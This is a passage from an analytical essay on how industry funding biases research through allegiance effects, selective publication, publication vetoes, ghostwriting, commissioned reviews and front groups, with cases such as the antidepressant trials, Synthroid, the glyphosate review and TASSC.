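Weatherall and colleagues describe the policymakers as updating rationally on the evidence they have, but the policymakers naively treat the sponsor's studies as a random sample. A policymaker who knew how the sponsor chose them would learn little from another unfavourable study, and might ask how many favourable ones the sponsor had left out. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that people could adjust for this, but did not model it. The policymakers also count a study twice if they hear about it from both a scientist and the sponsor. Removing the double counting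 weakens the sponsor, though in the example above the number of scientists a policymaker has to hear from falls only from five to four.

The model shows that this strategy could work, but not how often it has worked. In real trials, the sponsorship effect Oostrom measured shrank when she gave larger trials more weight, which is one piece of evidence consistent with the model.

### Forensic experts who think they work for one side

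In both models, sponsorship never changes a researcher's mind. It is hard to tell whether it does in reality, because sponsors choose whom to pay. United States courts offer a useful comparison because prosecution and defence lawyers often hire their own psychologists to assess the same offender. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) describes a comparison of psychopathy scores from 23 sexual violence trials in Texas, where the prosecution's experts gave scores about one standard deviation higher than the defence's. Palo Alto University's *Rapid Growth of PCL-R Use in U.S. Courts* reports a gap of 7 points in a later set of cases. That gap is large, given that the average score in those cases was only about 3 points above the average for male prisoners in North America.

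But perhaps prosecutors simply hire psychologists who tend to give high scores. Some experts also choose sides themselves. In a survey of 206 forensic psychologists that Short cites, 9% said they would work on a death penalty case only for the defence.

*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) ruled out selection effects by assigning experts to sides at random. The researchers gave experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists two days of training. In return, the experts agreed to do paid work on what they were told was a large review of offenders' files for a state agency. Weeks later they came back and met a lawyer who claimed to represent either the prosecution or the defence. The researchers paid 108 of them to score files, without telling them that everyone had the same four.

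Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave offenders higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. On the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which relies heavily on the expert's judgment, the statistically significant gaps ranged from 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations, according to Short. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert 65% to 73% of the time, rather than 50%. On the Static-99R, a more structured test, the gaps were 0.14 to 0.42 standard deviations and, according to Short, not statistically significant.

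Murrie acknowledged in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert gave biased scores. The experiment also compared prosecution experts only with defence experts, so it can't show which side's scores were less accurate.

Every expert received $400 a day regardless of the scores they gave, so the bias did not require a financial reward for favourable scores. Believing they were on one side, after a short meeting with its lawyer, was enough. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that people in this position may feel part of a team, and that tunnel vision may lead them to emphasise evidence that supports their side. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations or show whether the experts would have behaved the same way without a fee.

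*(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) reports that the experts knew about bias in general but often had a "blind spot" about their own. After the experiment, the researchers sent participants their scores to compare with those of others, but the blind spot remained, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. If sponsored scientists are similar, their sincere assurances that funding has not affected them are weak evidence.

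Reminding people to be impartial may not help either. Short gave 38 people a transcript of a police interrogation and material from a defence team, and told some of them about an expert witness's duty to the court. The reminder did not reduce their bias towards the defence, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

### Investigators with personal ties to the manufacturer

A grant usually goes to a university, while a consulting fee goes to the researcher personally. If dependence affects judgment, personal payments might matter even after accounting for who funded the trial. Earlier studies of this question had conflicting results. *The ties that bind* (Lundh and Bero, 2017) says this is partly because researchers with personal ties also tend to run industry-funded trials.

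Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017), in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, tried to separate the two. For 195 drug trials published in 2013, they checked whether the first or last author had a personal financial tie to the drug's manufacturer. They searched the papers, the authors' other publications, Google, and databases of payments and patents, and found ties that 34 investigators had not declared in the trial report. Of the 195 trials, 132 had an investigator with a tie.

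The drug succeeded on the trial's main measure in 78% of trials with personal ties (103 of 132) and 52% of those without (33 of 63), a risk ratio of 1.49. The odds ratio was 3.23, and it rose to 3.57 (95% interval 1.7 to 7.7) when Ahn and colleagues adjusted for industry funding, so funding alone does not explain the association with personal ties. Adjusting for features such as sample size, comparator and type of endpoint barely changed the odds ratio.

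The trials without industry funding would give the clearest evidence, because a sponsor's control of the trial could not explain the results. Among these trials, the odds of success were 2.53 times as high when investigators had declared a tie, but the interval runs from 0.42 to 15, so we can conclude very little from this comparison. An investigator had a tie in 31% of these trials, which a comparison based on funding statements would count as independent, as with the reviews of sweetened drinks.

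Ahn and colleagues say that their results cannot establish cause. Industrial selection could produce the same pattern if companies hire consultants who already believe in a drug or use methods that favour it. The payments might even follow the results, since they searched for undeclared ties in the two years before each paper appeared online, when many of the trials would have been under way or finished. A company with a successful trial has a reason to pay the investigators to give talks about it. Companies may also be less likely to publish failed trials by investigators they pay.

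Authors' conflicts of interest are not always associated with results that favour the funder. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of 178 hand surgery trials, found no link between the two.

Ahn and colleagues gave a travel payment and a job with the manufacturer equal weight as ties, so their odds ratio doesn't show whether small gifts affect a researcher's judgment. They cite experiments in which people gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. One explanation is moral licensing, the feeling that bias is acceptable because the other person has been warned.

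Some influence is conscious. Ahn and colleagues cite a 2002 survey of 3,247 scientists in which 15.5% admitted changing the design, methods or results of a study because of pressure from a funder. The true share could be higher, since people may not want to admit this. But the figure covers all funders, not only companies, and includes design changes that may have been harmless.

### Days of work and years of dependence

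Murrie's experts worked for their supposed employer for a day or so, while a scientist may depend on a company for decades, with a laboratory and several salaries at stake. The longer relationship seems likely to have a stronger effect. Short makes a similar point about real court cases, where experts spend much more time with the lawyers who hire them and often see different information. The gap between the two sides was larger in the Texas trials than in the experiment, as we would expect if longer relationships had a stronger effect. But lawyers in those trials had also chosen their experts, which could account for the difference.

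Scientists have some protection that court experts lack. A company's trial usually has a written protocol, a fixed main outcome and blinded staff, so individual researchers have fewer chances to bias the results. The smaller gaps on the Static-99R suggest that such structure helps. Structure helps least in reviews, where the funding effect tends to look largest.

Researchers with long careers also have time to discover their mistakes, and a reputation to lose if they don't admit them. The experts in Murrie's study had no chance to compare their scores with what the offenders later did. But experience alone doesn't protect much against bias, since these experts were practising professionals whose ethical codes already required them to be impartial.

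Selection and dependence can also reinforce each other. A company may fund a researcher because of sincerely held views. If later evidence goes against those views, the researcher has to give up the funding to say so, and may find the evidence less convincing than it is. Researchers who do change their minds can lose their funding, as Winkle did, so a later survey of the field would find that most of those still sponsored had sincerely held the same opinion all along.

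## How results are withheld, reworded or written by the sponsor

After a trial, someone has to analyse the data, write a paper, agree on its authors and send it to a journal. A sponsor can intervene at any of these steps, and readers will rarely notice because they see only the paper. Most of the evidence about these steps comes from files that companies submit to regulators and internal documents that emerged in lawsuits.

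### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to rely on, state in advance how it will measure success, and later submit the results and raw data. The FDA's files therefore include trials that no journal published. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with any journal articles about the same trials.

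| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read every published article would have seen 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%. The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials positive, or 51%. Unpublished trials explain only about half of this gap. If the 51 articles had all agreed with the FDA, 37 of them (73%) would have been positive. The other 11 of the 48 looked positive because of how their authors reported them.

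In the FDA's data, the drugs beat the placebo by 0.31 standard deviations across all the trials and by 0.37 across the published ones. In the journal articles, the figure for the published trials was 0.41. Leaving trials unpublished therefore added about 0.06 to the apparent benefit, and the way authors reported the remaining trials added about 0.04.

Each of the 11 conflicting articles presented a favourable result as if it were the main one. Turner and colleagues found that nine of the articles left out the planned main outcome, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable result. Trials usually measure many outcomes, so researchers can often find a favourable one. If they test a useless drug on ten unrelated outcomes, there is about a 22% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant benefit.

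Six of the 11 articles described trials that the FDA called questionable. That category includes trials that failed on the main outcome but found significant benefits on several others, so some of the authors had real benefits to report. Turner and colleagues also ignored articles that covered several trials, and some of the 23 "unpublished" trials may have appeared in those.

Turner and colleagues say that the other trials may have gone unpublished because sponsors and authors did not submit them, or because journals turned them down. The comparison does not show which, but other evidence points more towards the first explanation. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* (Fugh-Berman, 2013) cites a study of papers presented at a gastroenterology conference. The researchers had never submitted 156 of the 206 papers that did not reach a journal. These were not all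 company studies, but Oostrom found that a drug's results affected publication mainly when its own maker was involved, which also suggests that companies did much of the choosing.

### Newer antidepressants

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Of the companies' 30 trials, 15 were positive, and all of those were published as positive. Seven of the other 15 (47%) were published with their disappointing results stated openly, compared with 11% for the older drugs.

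Six of the remaining eight trials were never published. The other two, both of the drug desvenlafaxine, were published together in one article that reported a significant benefit. Pooling can legitimately reveal an effect that each trial is too small to detect, but Turner and colleagues found no significant benefit when they pooled these two using the planned analysis. Their estimate was 0.10 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.28. The article used a different method of accounting for patients who dropped out. It did not give the two trials' separate results, which were not significant, until the fifth page of the results section.

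Reporting inflated the apparent benefit of the newer drugs by 0.05 standard deviations, half as much as for the older ones. The inflation fell less as a share of the benefit in the FDA's data, from 32% to 21% (0.05 / 0.24), because that benefit was also smaller for the newer drugs. The inflation disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

Five of the six missing trials tested vilazodone. Its sponsor ran seven trials and published only the two that succeeded. For the two most recently approved drugs, all five unsuccessful trials were published and accurately reported. With only four drugs, it is hard to tell whether companies in general have changed their behaviour or these companies simply differ.

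### Contracts that let a sponsor block a paper

Research contracts can let a sponsor restrict publication in several ways. If the sponsor owns the data, researchers may need its permission to analyse them, and it can give the data to someone else to write up. A right of review lets the sponsor read a draft before the journal does. This has legitimate uses, such as correcting errors or filing a patent application, but it also gives the sponsor time to press for changes or prepare a rebuttal. If the contract gives the sponsor a veto, the researchers cannot publish without its consent.

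Research gifts, like grants, can come with conditions on publication. Fugh-Berman cites a late-1990s survey of life scientists at the 50 American universities with the most federal research money. Of those who had received research gifts, 32% said the funder wanted to review any resulting articles before publication. The figure was 40% when the gift was biological material for experiments.

The best-known dispute over a veto concerned levothyroxine, a synthetic thyroid hormone for people whose own gland makes too little. In 1987 Flint Laboratories, which made the brand Synthroid, asked Betty Dong at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with three other versions. Dong signed a long contract that included a clause about publication. According to The Pharma Letter's *Generic and branded thyroid drugs equal*, both sides expected Synthroid to prove better, so the clause may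 have seemed unimportant.

By the time Dong had results, in 1990, a company called Boots owned the product. She had given each of 24 patients the four versions in turn. *Bioequivalence of generic and brand-name levothyroxine products in the treatment of hypothyroidism* (Dong, Hauck and colleagues, 1997) reports that the ratios between the products ran from 0.95 to 1.07. That was well within the FDA's limits for treating them as equivalent, and most patients could switch between them. The team estimated that using the cheaper versions would save the United States $356 million a year.

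Boots spent the next four years attacking the study. According to *Thyroid Storm*, an account by Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of *JAMA*, the university investigated the study and found it rigorous and fully in line with the contract. A department chairman at the university called the company's representatives "deceptive and self-serving".

After *JAMA* accepted the paper, Boots used the clause. The company was up for sale, and the paper could have harmed the deal, which eventually brought in $1.4 billion. The university's lawyers told Dong that the contract was legal and that the university would not defend her team if the company sued. She withdrew the paper 13 days before it was due to appear, the Los Angeles Times (1997) reported. The new owner, Knoll, allowed publication about two years later, under pressure from the FDA and bad publicity. The two-year delay could have cost patients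 and insurers up to about $700 million, if everyone would otherwise have switched immediately.

Knoll still insisted that the data did not support the conclusions. *Bioequivalence of Levothyroxine Preparations* (Wartofsky, 1997) also criticized the study's shortcomings within months. Readers could weigh that critique against the paper because both were in print, whereas before the paper was published they had only one side. *Limitations of Levothyroxine Bioequivalence Evaluation* (Mayor, Orlando and Kurtz, 1995) had already described what appears to be the same trial, with 24 patients and four products, and called it "An Attempted Study" in its subtitle.

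### Conclusions that go further than the results

Rewording is harder to measure than withholding, and the Cochrane finding that results and conclusions agree less often in sponsored studies is only suggestive evidence of it. Meta-analyses make a good test because each produces a pooled number that readers can compare with how the authors describe it.

*Financial ties and concordance between results and conclusions in meta-analyses* (Yank, Rennie and Bero, 2007) examined pooled studies of drugs for high blood pressure. Authors with financial ties to a single drug company were more likely than others to reach conclusions that favoured its drug, but their results were not significantly more favourable. The difference appeared only in how they interpreted the results. If the company had influenced the choice of trials or the calculations, the results should have differed too.

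This finding depends on the coding, which one critic challenged in *How valid were the assessments of concordance between results and conclusions?*, a response on the *BMJ*'s website. For most articles, a single person had judged whether the results and conclusions were favourable, knowing who had paid and expecting to find a link. The critic checked a few of the articles that supposedly had favourable conclusions without favourable results. The second reported only that losartan, a drug from the company with ties to the paper, was about as effective as three rivals. The critic's company writes manuscripts for drug companies, but anyone can check the example, and the coding does look like a mistake.

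*Influence of pharmaceutical funding on the conclusions of meta-analyses*, the *BMJ*'s editorial on the study, acknowledged that the coding was unblinded but considered the main findings "likely to be robust". One miscoded article does not overturn them, but without a blinded recount it is hard to say how many others were miscoded.

Other comparisons show a similar pattern, though the numbers are small. Among the reviews of artificially sweetened drinks that Mandrioli and colleagues collected, 19 had results clear enough to classify. The conclusions matched the results in all eight reviews by authors without ties to the food industry, but in only six of the 11 by authors with ties. The other five had no company sponsor, but their authors still drew favourable conclusions from unfavourable results.

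An earlier study matched industry-supported meta-analyses with Cochrane reviews of the same drugs and diseases. The results were similar, but the industry-supported meta-analyses were more likely to recommend the new drug. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*, by the same team, found that 4 of 10 industry-supported meta-analyses recommended the new drug without reservations, compared with 4 of 18 others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.57). In all four industry-supported meta-analyses that did so, the supporting company sold the new drug but not the one it was compared with.

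A conclusion can also help a company without mentioning its drug. Fugh-Berman lists messages that companies try to place in articles, for example that doctors underdiagnose a disease or that a rival's drug has serious drawbacks. An author who lets a company review or edit a draft may not recognise such a message as advertising.

### Papers that companies write for academics

Ghostwriting is writing much of a paper without being listed as an author. The named author is usually an academic whose reputation makes the paper more persuasive. Drug companies often hire a medical communications firm, which plans the article, has a professional writer draft it, and recruits an academic to be named as its author. Fugh-Berman distinguishes this from ghost-management, in which the academics write the paper but the company supplies the statistics or "editorial assistance". A medical writer is not a ghostwriter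 if the paper names them and clearly describes what they did.

Lawsuits have exposed many of the known cases. One concerned Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Joseph Ross and colleagues studied Merck's internal documents and found that company employees had written papers about trials that then listed academics as first authors. Merck had also used publishing firms to draft review articles before academics signed on as authors.

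Documents from another case show how a company can use ghostwriting to counter an unwelcome result. A large public trial had found that the risks of hormone treatment after the menopause outweighed its benefits. In 2005 DesignWrite, a writing firm working for Wyeth, the maker of the leading hormone product, outlined an article arguing that the trial was flawed and that the hormones might still prevent disease in younger women. The outline already had a title and listed the kinds of evidence to use.

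Ghostwriters can also misreport a trial. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle several allegations, including that it had promoted the antidepressant Paxil for unapproved uses. According to the plea agreement, as Fugh-Berman describes it, the company had hired contractors to ghostwrite "false and misleading" articles. The articles reported that a trial had shown Paxil to be safe and effective for depressed adolescents, although the trial had failed on both its main and secondary outcomes.

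Academics risked little by taking part in ghostwriting. In 2010 only 13 of the 50 leading American academic medical centres had a policy banning it, and by 2013, according to Fugh-Berman, no researcher in the country had faced sanctions for it.

### The retracted glyphosate review

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup, a weedkiller that Monsanto developed. In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* which concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans" under normal use. Other researchers cited it more than 600 times, and governments relied on it in their assessments.

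In 2017, lawyers for people with cancer made Monsanto's internal emails public. In one, the executive William Heydens suggested saving money on a new paper by having company staff write it, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that Monsanto had handled a review published in 2000 the same way.

The journal retracted the review in November 2025. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) explains that Martin van den Berg, one of the journal's two chief editors, had heard nothing about the matter until two academics, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, asked him to act that July. His main reason for the retraction was that Monsanto employees had apparently helped to write the review without being named as authors. He also objected that its conclusions about cancer were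 based on unpublished Monsanto studies when other evidence existed. The named authors had also apparently not disclosed financial ties to the company, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Fresh controversy about the active ingredient in Roundup*.

Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, replied that Monsanto's involvement "did not rise to the level of authorship" and pointed out that the authors had thanked Monsanto's scientists for "significant contributions" in the acknowledgements. Williams is the only author still alive, and his college said in 2017 that it had found no evidence he broke its rule against ghostwriting. The emails are stronger evidence than the acknowledgement, because Heydens had no reason to exaggerate to a colleague. But his single remark, made years later, does not establish how much of the text Monsanto wrote.

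More than 60 scientists have asked the journal to reverse its retraction of the review. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that nobody has found a scientific flaw in the review and that retracting a sound paper is censorship. They say regulators and expert panels with access to all the data later reached similar conclusions. Many of the signatories are university professors, but two list Dow Chemical as an affiliation, and five list Exponent, a consulting firm that companies hire in disputes like this one. Christopher Borgert, who organised the appeal, has worked for both Monsanto and Bayer. He told Undark (*Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper*, 2026) that academics have a conflict of interest too, because finding harm advances their careers.

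The two sides disagree about the missing evidence. Borgert and colleagues say that the review left out unpublished studies because other companies owned them, and that it said so. According to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025), van den Berg objects that the review ignored published research by outsiders. Lack of access would excuse leaving out the unpublished studies but not the published ones.

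Borgert and colleagues are right that a retraction over authorship does not make glyphosate dangerous. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it as "probably" carcinogenic in 2015, while many regulators consider it safe when used as directed. In *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer*, the epidemiologist Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz, writing as Health Nerd (2026), argues without needing the 2000 review that the data do not support much of a link.

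Their claim that hidden authorship is no scientific flaw is weaker. A review depends heavily on its authors' judgment, and readers of this one thought that judgment came from three outsiders. Some later assessments cited the review, so they were not completely independent of it. The US Environmental Protection Agency also relied on a 2013 paper that found glyphosate safe. The agency had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto ghostwrote that paper, according to a memo described in SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a "Ghost Writer"* (2026).

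### Commissioned reviews

A sponsor can also pay for a review that the named authors write themselves. In the 1960s the Sugar Research Foundation paid Harvard nutritionists to review the evidence on diet and heart disease. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published their article in 1967. The nutritionists blamed fat and cholesterol, played down the evidence against sugar, and did not mention the foundation's funding. Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz later found letters showing that the foundation had set the review's objective, supplied articles for it and seen drafts.

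The foundation then paid for a rat study at the University of Birmingham. Early results suggested that sugar raised the level of an enzyme that other researchers had linked to bladder cancer. The foundation stopped the funding, and the results were never published. The Sugar Association, the foundation's successor, has said that the study was late and over budget. That may be true, but the foundation also had a reason to welcome the end of the study.

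The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer argue that this was not a conspiracy by the standards of the time. Food companies routinely paid for nutrition research, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* did not yet have a disclosure policy. The Harvard researchers already believed that fat mattered more than sugar. These are good reasons not to accuse them of selling their opinions. But the foundation could have picked them for those opinions, and the journal's readers in 1967 had no way of knowing whether it had.

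Companies now often commission such reviews from consulting firms when they face a lawsuit or a new regulation. David Michaels, a professor of public health, gave several examples in a talk recorded in the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023), including one about PFOA, an industrial chemical that had contaminated drinking water. Between 2005 and 2013, independent scientists studied exposed workers and residents and found probable links with kidney and testicular cancer. In 2014, while Minnesota was suing 3M over contaminated water, 3M hired the consulting firm Exponent to review the published studies. Exponent concluded that they did not support the idea that PFOA caused cancer in humans. 3M later settled the case for $850 million.

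Michaels's examples show how firms use commissioned reviews, but not how often such reviews are mistaken, because he chose cases in which the evidence went against the companies. He has also testified, unpaid, against a talcum powder manufacturer. A settlement does not prove that the review was wrong.

Consultants can also reanalyse someone else's data. Government scientists had linked diesel exhaust to lung cancer in miners, and federal law let outsiders obtain the raw data. When consultants for engine manufacturers changed the assumptions of the analysis, the link disappeared. Reanalysis is normal in science and sometimes exposes real errors, but a study like this allows many defensible choices about how to estimate exposure and which miners to include. A client who pays for several versions and releases only one has the same advantage as a company that publishes two trials out of seven.

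## Industry-funded advocacy groups presented as independent

Regulators, journalists and voters tend to discount what a company says about its own products, so a company can promote a favourable study through a front group, which an industry funds or directs but which presents itself as independent. The company or its public relations firm supplies the money and the agenda, and scientists or former politicians lend their credentials. The group talks to reporters, writes opinion pieces and comments on proposed rules. It either does not disclose the funder or recruits enough other donors that the funder becomes one name on a long list.

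The tobacco companies' internal documents contain the fullest record of how such a group works.

### The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition

In 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a report linking second-hand smoke to cancer. Philip Morris wanted to discredit the agency, but according to one of its strategy documents, the issue of smoke alone would not be enough, and the company had to bring together all of the EPA's enemies. Rampton and Stauber quote this document and several other internal memos in *How Big Tobacco Helped Create "the Junkman"*. Philip Morris already employed Burson-Marsteller, a public relations firm that had spent millions in tobacco money on the National Smokers Alliance, a supposedly independent group of ordinary smokers. That connection had attracted publicity, so the company gave the new project to another firm, APCO Associates, for $37,500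 a month plus expenses.

The new group was The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition (TASSC). APCO Associates' *Revised Plan for the Public Launching of TASSC (Through 1993)* (1993) lists among its goals preparing a grassroots campaign "to assist Philip Morris with its issues nationally and in target states" and making TASSC a credible source for reporters who question scientific studies. APCO chose the launch cities partly by where Philip Morris planned to be active in 1994. It avoided Washington and New York, with their "cynical reporters", and preferred smaller markets where it expected "less reviewing/challenging of TASSC messages". Members would receive a kit with suggested text for opinion pieces. The launch would cost $74,700 with a six-city media tour, or $59,100 with a three-city tour.

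APCO also managed the group's spokesman, Garrey Carruthers, a former governor of New Mexico, and budgeted $5,000 a month to pay him. According to Rampton and Stauber, Philip Morris set aside $880,000 for TASSC in 1994. They give the same figure for the company's payment to a lobbyist's firm to set up a separate think tank, so one of the two may be a mistake.

In its press releases, TASSC claimed to be a "grassroots-based, not-for-profit watchdog group" whose members came from industry as well as from universities and independent bodies. If reporters asked, Philip Morris planned not to deny being a member, but to refuse to say how much it paid and refer them to TASSC's phone line, which an APCO employee answered. When a Denver radio station asked Carruthers who was paying, he named no one and replied that the group did not want to look like a "crusader for a single industry" and was not there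 to defend tobacco, chemicals or oil.

Most of what TASSC published had nothing to do with tobacco. The group criticised rules on asbestos, dioxin and radon, and often mentioned Alar, a pesticide that consumers had forced apple growers to stop using. One paid article added second-hand smoke to this list, claiming that studies had not shown it to cause cancer. The same article cited C. Everett Koop, a former US surgeon general, in defence of Alar, without mentioning that he was a prominent critic of second-hand smoke. TASSC also paid for a poll of scientists. Its newsletter reported that the scientists were increasingly worried about the misuse of science in policymaking, and offered policymakers five "guiding scientific principles" (Climate Files, *1994 TASSC Newsletter “The Catalyst”*).

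Executives from Exxon, General Motors, Dow Chemical and Procter & Gamble supported TASSC. Many of these companies had their own disputes with regulators, and some of the scientists who joined presumably believed in the cause. TASSC was therefore a real coalition in one sense, but its members' sincerity made it more effective at concealing Philip Morris's role.

Rampton and Stauber's article is openly hostile, but its quotations from the launch plan match the original. In *Constructing “Sound Science” and “Good Epidemiology”*, a peer-reviewed study of Philip Morris documents, Ong and Glantz (2001) also concluded that the company brought in other industries and issues to obscure its own role.

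TASSC's effect is much harder to determine. Rampton and Stauber cite a survey of 258 newspaper articles from 1996 to 1998 that used the phrase "junk science". The phrase referred to arguments by environmentalists, other critics of companies or lawyers suing companies in 62% of the articles, and to science that companies had manipulated in only 8%. TASSC had promoted the first usage, but so had many businesses with their own reasons.

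### Good epidemiology practices

Philip Morris also tried to change how scientists judge evidence. It modified "Good Epidemiology Practices", a set of standards proposed by the Chemical Manufacturers Association. Most of the original standards may have been sensible, but the company wanted a threshold below which nobody would treat a statistical link as a health risk. At the National Academies workshop, Martin McKee said the industry got epidemiologists to agree to a code that discounted any relative risk below 2, meaning any less than a doubling of risk. Many of the epidemiologists did not know that tobacco companies were funding them. Studies of passive smoking at the time typically found a relative risk of about 1.3.

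UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001) describes seminars on these standards in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China between 1994 and 2000. The seminars appeared independent and also covered other industries' problems, but the documents connect Philip Morris to every seminar. One target was a large European study of passive smoking and lung cancer, then under way. If regulators had adopted the threshold in time, they could have dismissed the study's findings without disputing its data.

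### Food industry groups

Critics often describe the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI) as a front group for food and drink companies. Laura Schmidt called it that at the workshop and noted that it funds the journal *Nutrition Reviews*, which she said meant an industry front group was "driving" the journal. Funding a journal gives a funder some power over it, but does not show that the editors take instructions. Schmidt also listed sponsors of ordinary professional societies. The American Society for Nutrition, for example, received money from Mars, Danone and the Sugar Association. A society that names its sponsors may still be biased, but it is not concealing its funding as a front group might.

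Tobacco companies used ILSI too. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship*, a study of Philip Morris's links with a research institute in Bangkok, includes ILSI among the "seemingly independent organisations" at which tobacco companies funded research. An organisation with many corporate donors can be useful to a company from outside its field, because few readers of a paper on nutrition or toxicology would think to look for tobacco funding.

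In 2015 the *New York Times* reported that Coca-Cola was funding the Global Energy Balance Network, a group of academics who shifted the blame for obesity from bad diets to lack of exercise. Schmidt said there is good evidence that exercise helps people keep weight off after losing it, but less evidence that inactivity explains why they gained it. The group's message was therefore partly true, which made it more persuasive.

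Schmidt cited a review that found 389 Coca-Cola-funded papers in 169 journals between 2008 and 2016, and said most of them blamed obesity on inactivity. Fabbri's team found a lower figure, about 40%, for research on physical activity, but they relied partly on Coca-Cola's incomplete public list, which the company published in response to the *New York Times* report.

### Created, funded or converted

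Industry money can play different roles in advocacy groups, though critics tend to call any group that receives it a front. Philip Morris created TASSC, but it also planned joint campaigns against cigarette taxes with existing groups that already opposed taxes, such as Americans for Tax Reform. Rampton and Stauber describe these allies as libertarian, but their list includes Citizens for Tax Justice, which campaigns for higher taxes on the rich. It could sincerely object to cigarette taxes because they take a larger share of poor people's income. Paying such groups changes how often the public hears from them without changing their views.

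The third possibility is that a group changes its position after it receives money. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the American Academy of Pediatric Dentistry, which accepted $1 million from Coca-Cola's foundation. The academy had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began to call the evidence "unclear". The donation supposedly came without conditions, but that is little reassurance, because the forensic experts in Murrie's experiment favoured the side they thought had hired them even though nobody told them to.

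Other cases are harder to classify. When New York City tried to ban large sugary drinks, the Hispanic Federation and the local chapter of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, argued in court that the ban would hurt minorities disproportionately. Both had received money from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo, and the judge who struck down the ban cited their briefs. The groups may have already believed the argument, come to believe it after the grants, or just had more reason to make it. Elsewhere, electricity companies gave money to NAACP chapters and then asked for their support on rules that favoured fossil fuels. The NAACP's national office published a paper denouncing the practice, which suggests it thought some chapters had gone against the organisation's interests.

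Funding alone cannot show which explanation is right. Coca-Cola and PepsiCo gave money to 95 national health organisations between 2011 and 2015, but the study that counted them did not examine whether any changed their positions.

### Grants and comments on US regulations

Bertrand and colleagues looked for a broader pattern in the comments organisations send to US regulators. Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain how they addressed them. The researchers collected about 980,000 comments by organisations from 2003 to 2016. They then used tax forms to find grants from large companies' foundations to the nonprofits that had commented.

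They first tested whether a nonprofit is more likely to comment on the same rule as a company after the company gives it a grant. In an average year, 0.175% of all possible company-nonprofit pairs commented on the same rule. The table shows how much higher the chance was if the company had given the nonprofit money that year or the year before. The last column is calculated from the published estimates and standard errors.

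| What the comparison accounts for | Increase (percentage points) | Increase relative to the average (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Year only | 1.167 | 667% (624–709%) |
| Year, and how active each company and nonprofit is in general | 0.727 | 415% (376–455%) |
| Year, and the usual behaviour of the same pair | 0.133 | 76% (33–119%) |
| Same pair, and how active each was in that year | 0.080 | 46% (5–86%) |

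Most of the raw association between grants and comments disappears when Bertrand and colleagues compare each company-nonprofit pair only with itself across years. For example, a drug company gives to health charities, and both comment on health rules whether or not there was a grant that year. The remaining 76% increase is still large. In the strictest comparison, comments were not associated with grants made the following year, so companies do not appear to be rewarding nonprofits afterwards.

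The second test was whether the comments became more alike. A computer program compared the words in each pair of comments, giving more weight to words that few other comments used. After a grant, a nonprofit's comment was 0.06 standard deviations closer to the company's than was usual for that pair, which is a small difference. If similarity follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen pair of comments after a grant would be more alike than one without a grant about 52% of the time, instead of 50%. The 95% interval is about −0.01 to 0.13, so the estimate is also compatible with no change.

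Two comments can use similar words and still disagree, as when opponents in a debate about mortgage deposits both write about mortgage deposits. Bertrand and colleagues therefore also compared how negative the comments were. They found that grants made no clear difference, and concluded that nonprofits were probably not using the company's words to argue against it. But the result also provides no evidence that a nonprofit's tone moved closer to the company's. There is much stronger evidence that grants change when nonprofits comment than that they change what nonprofits say.

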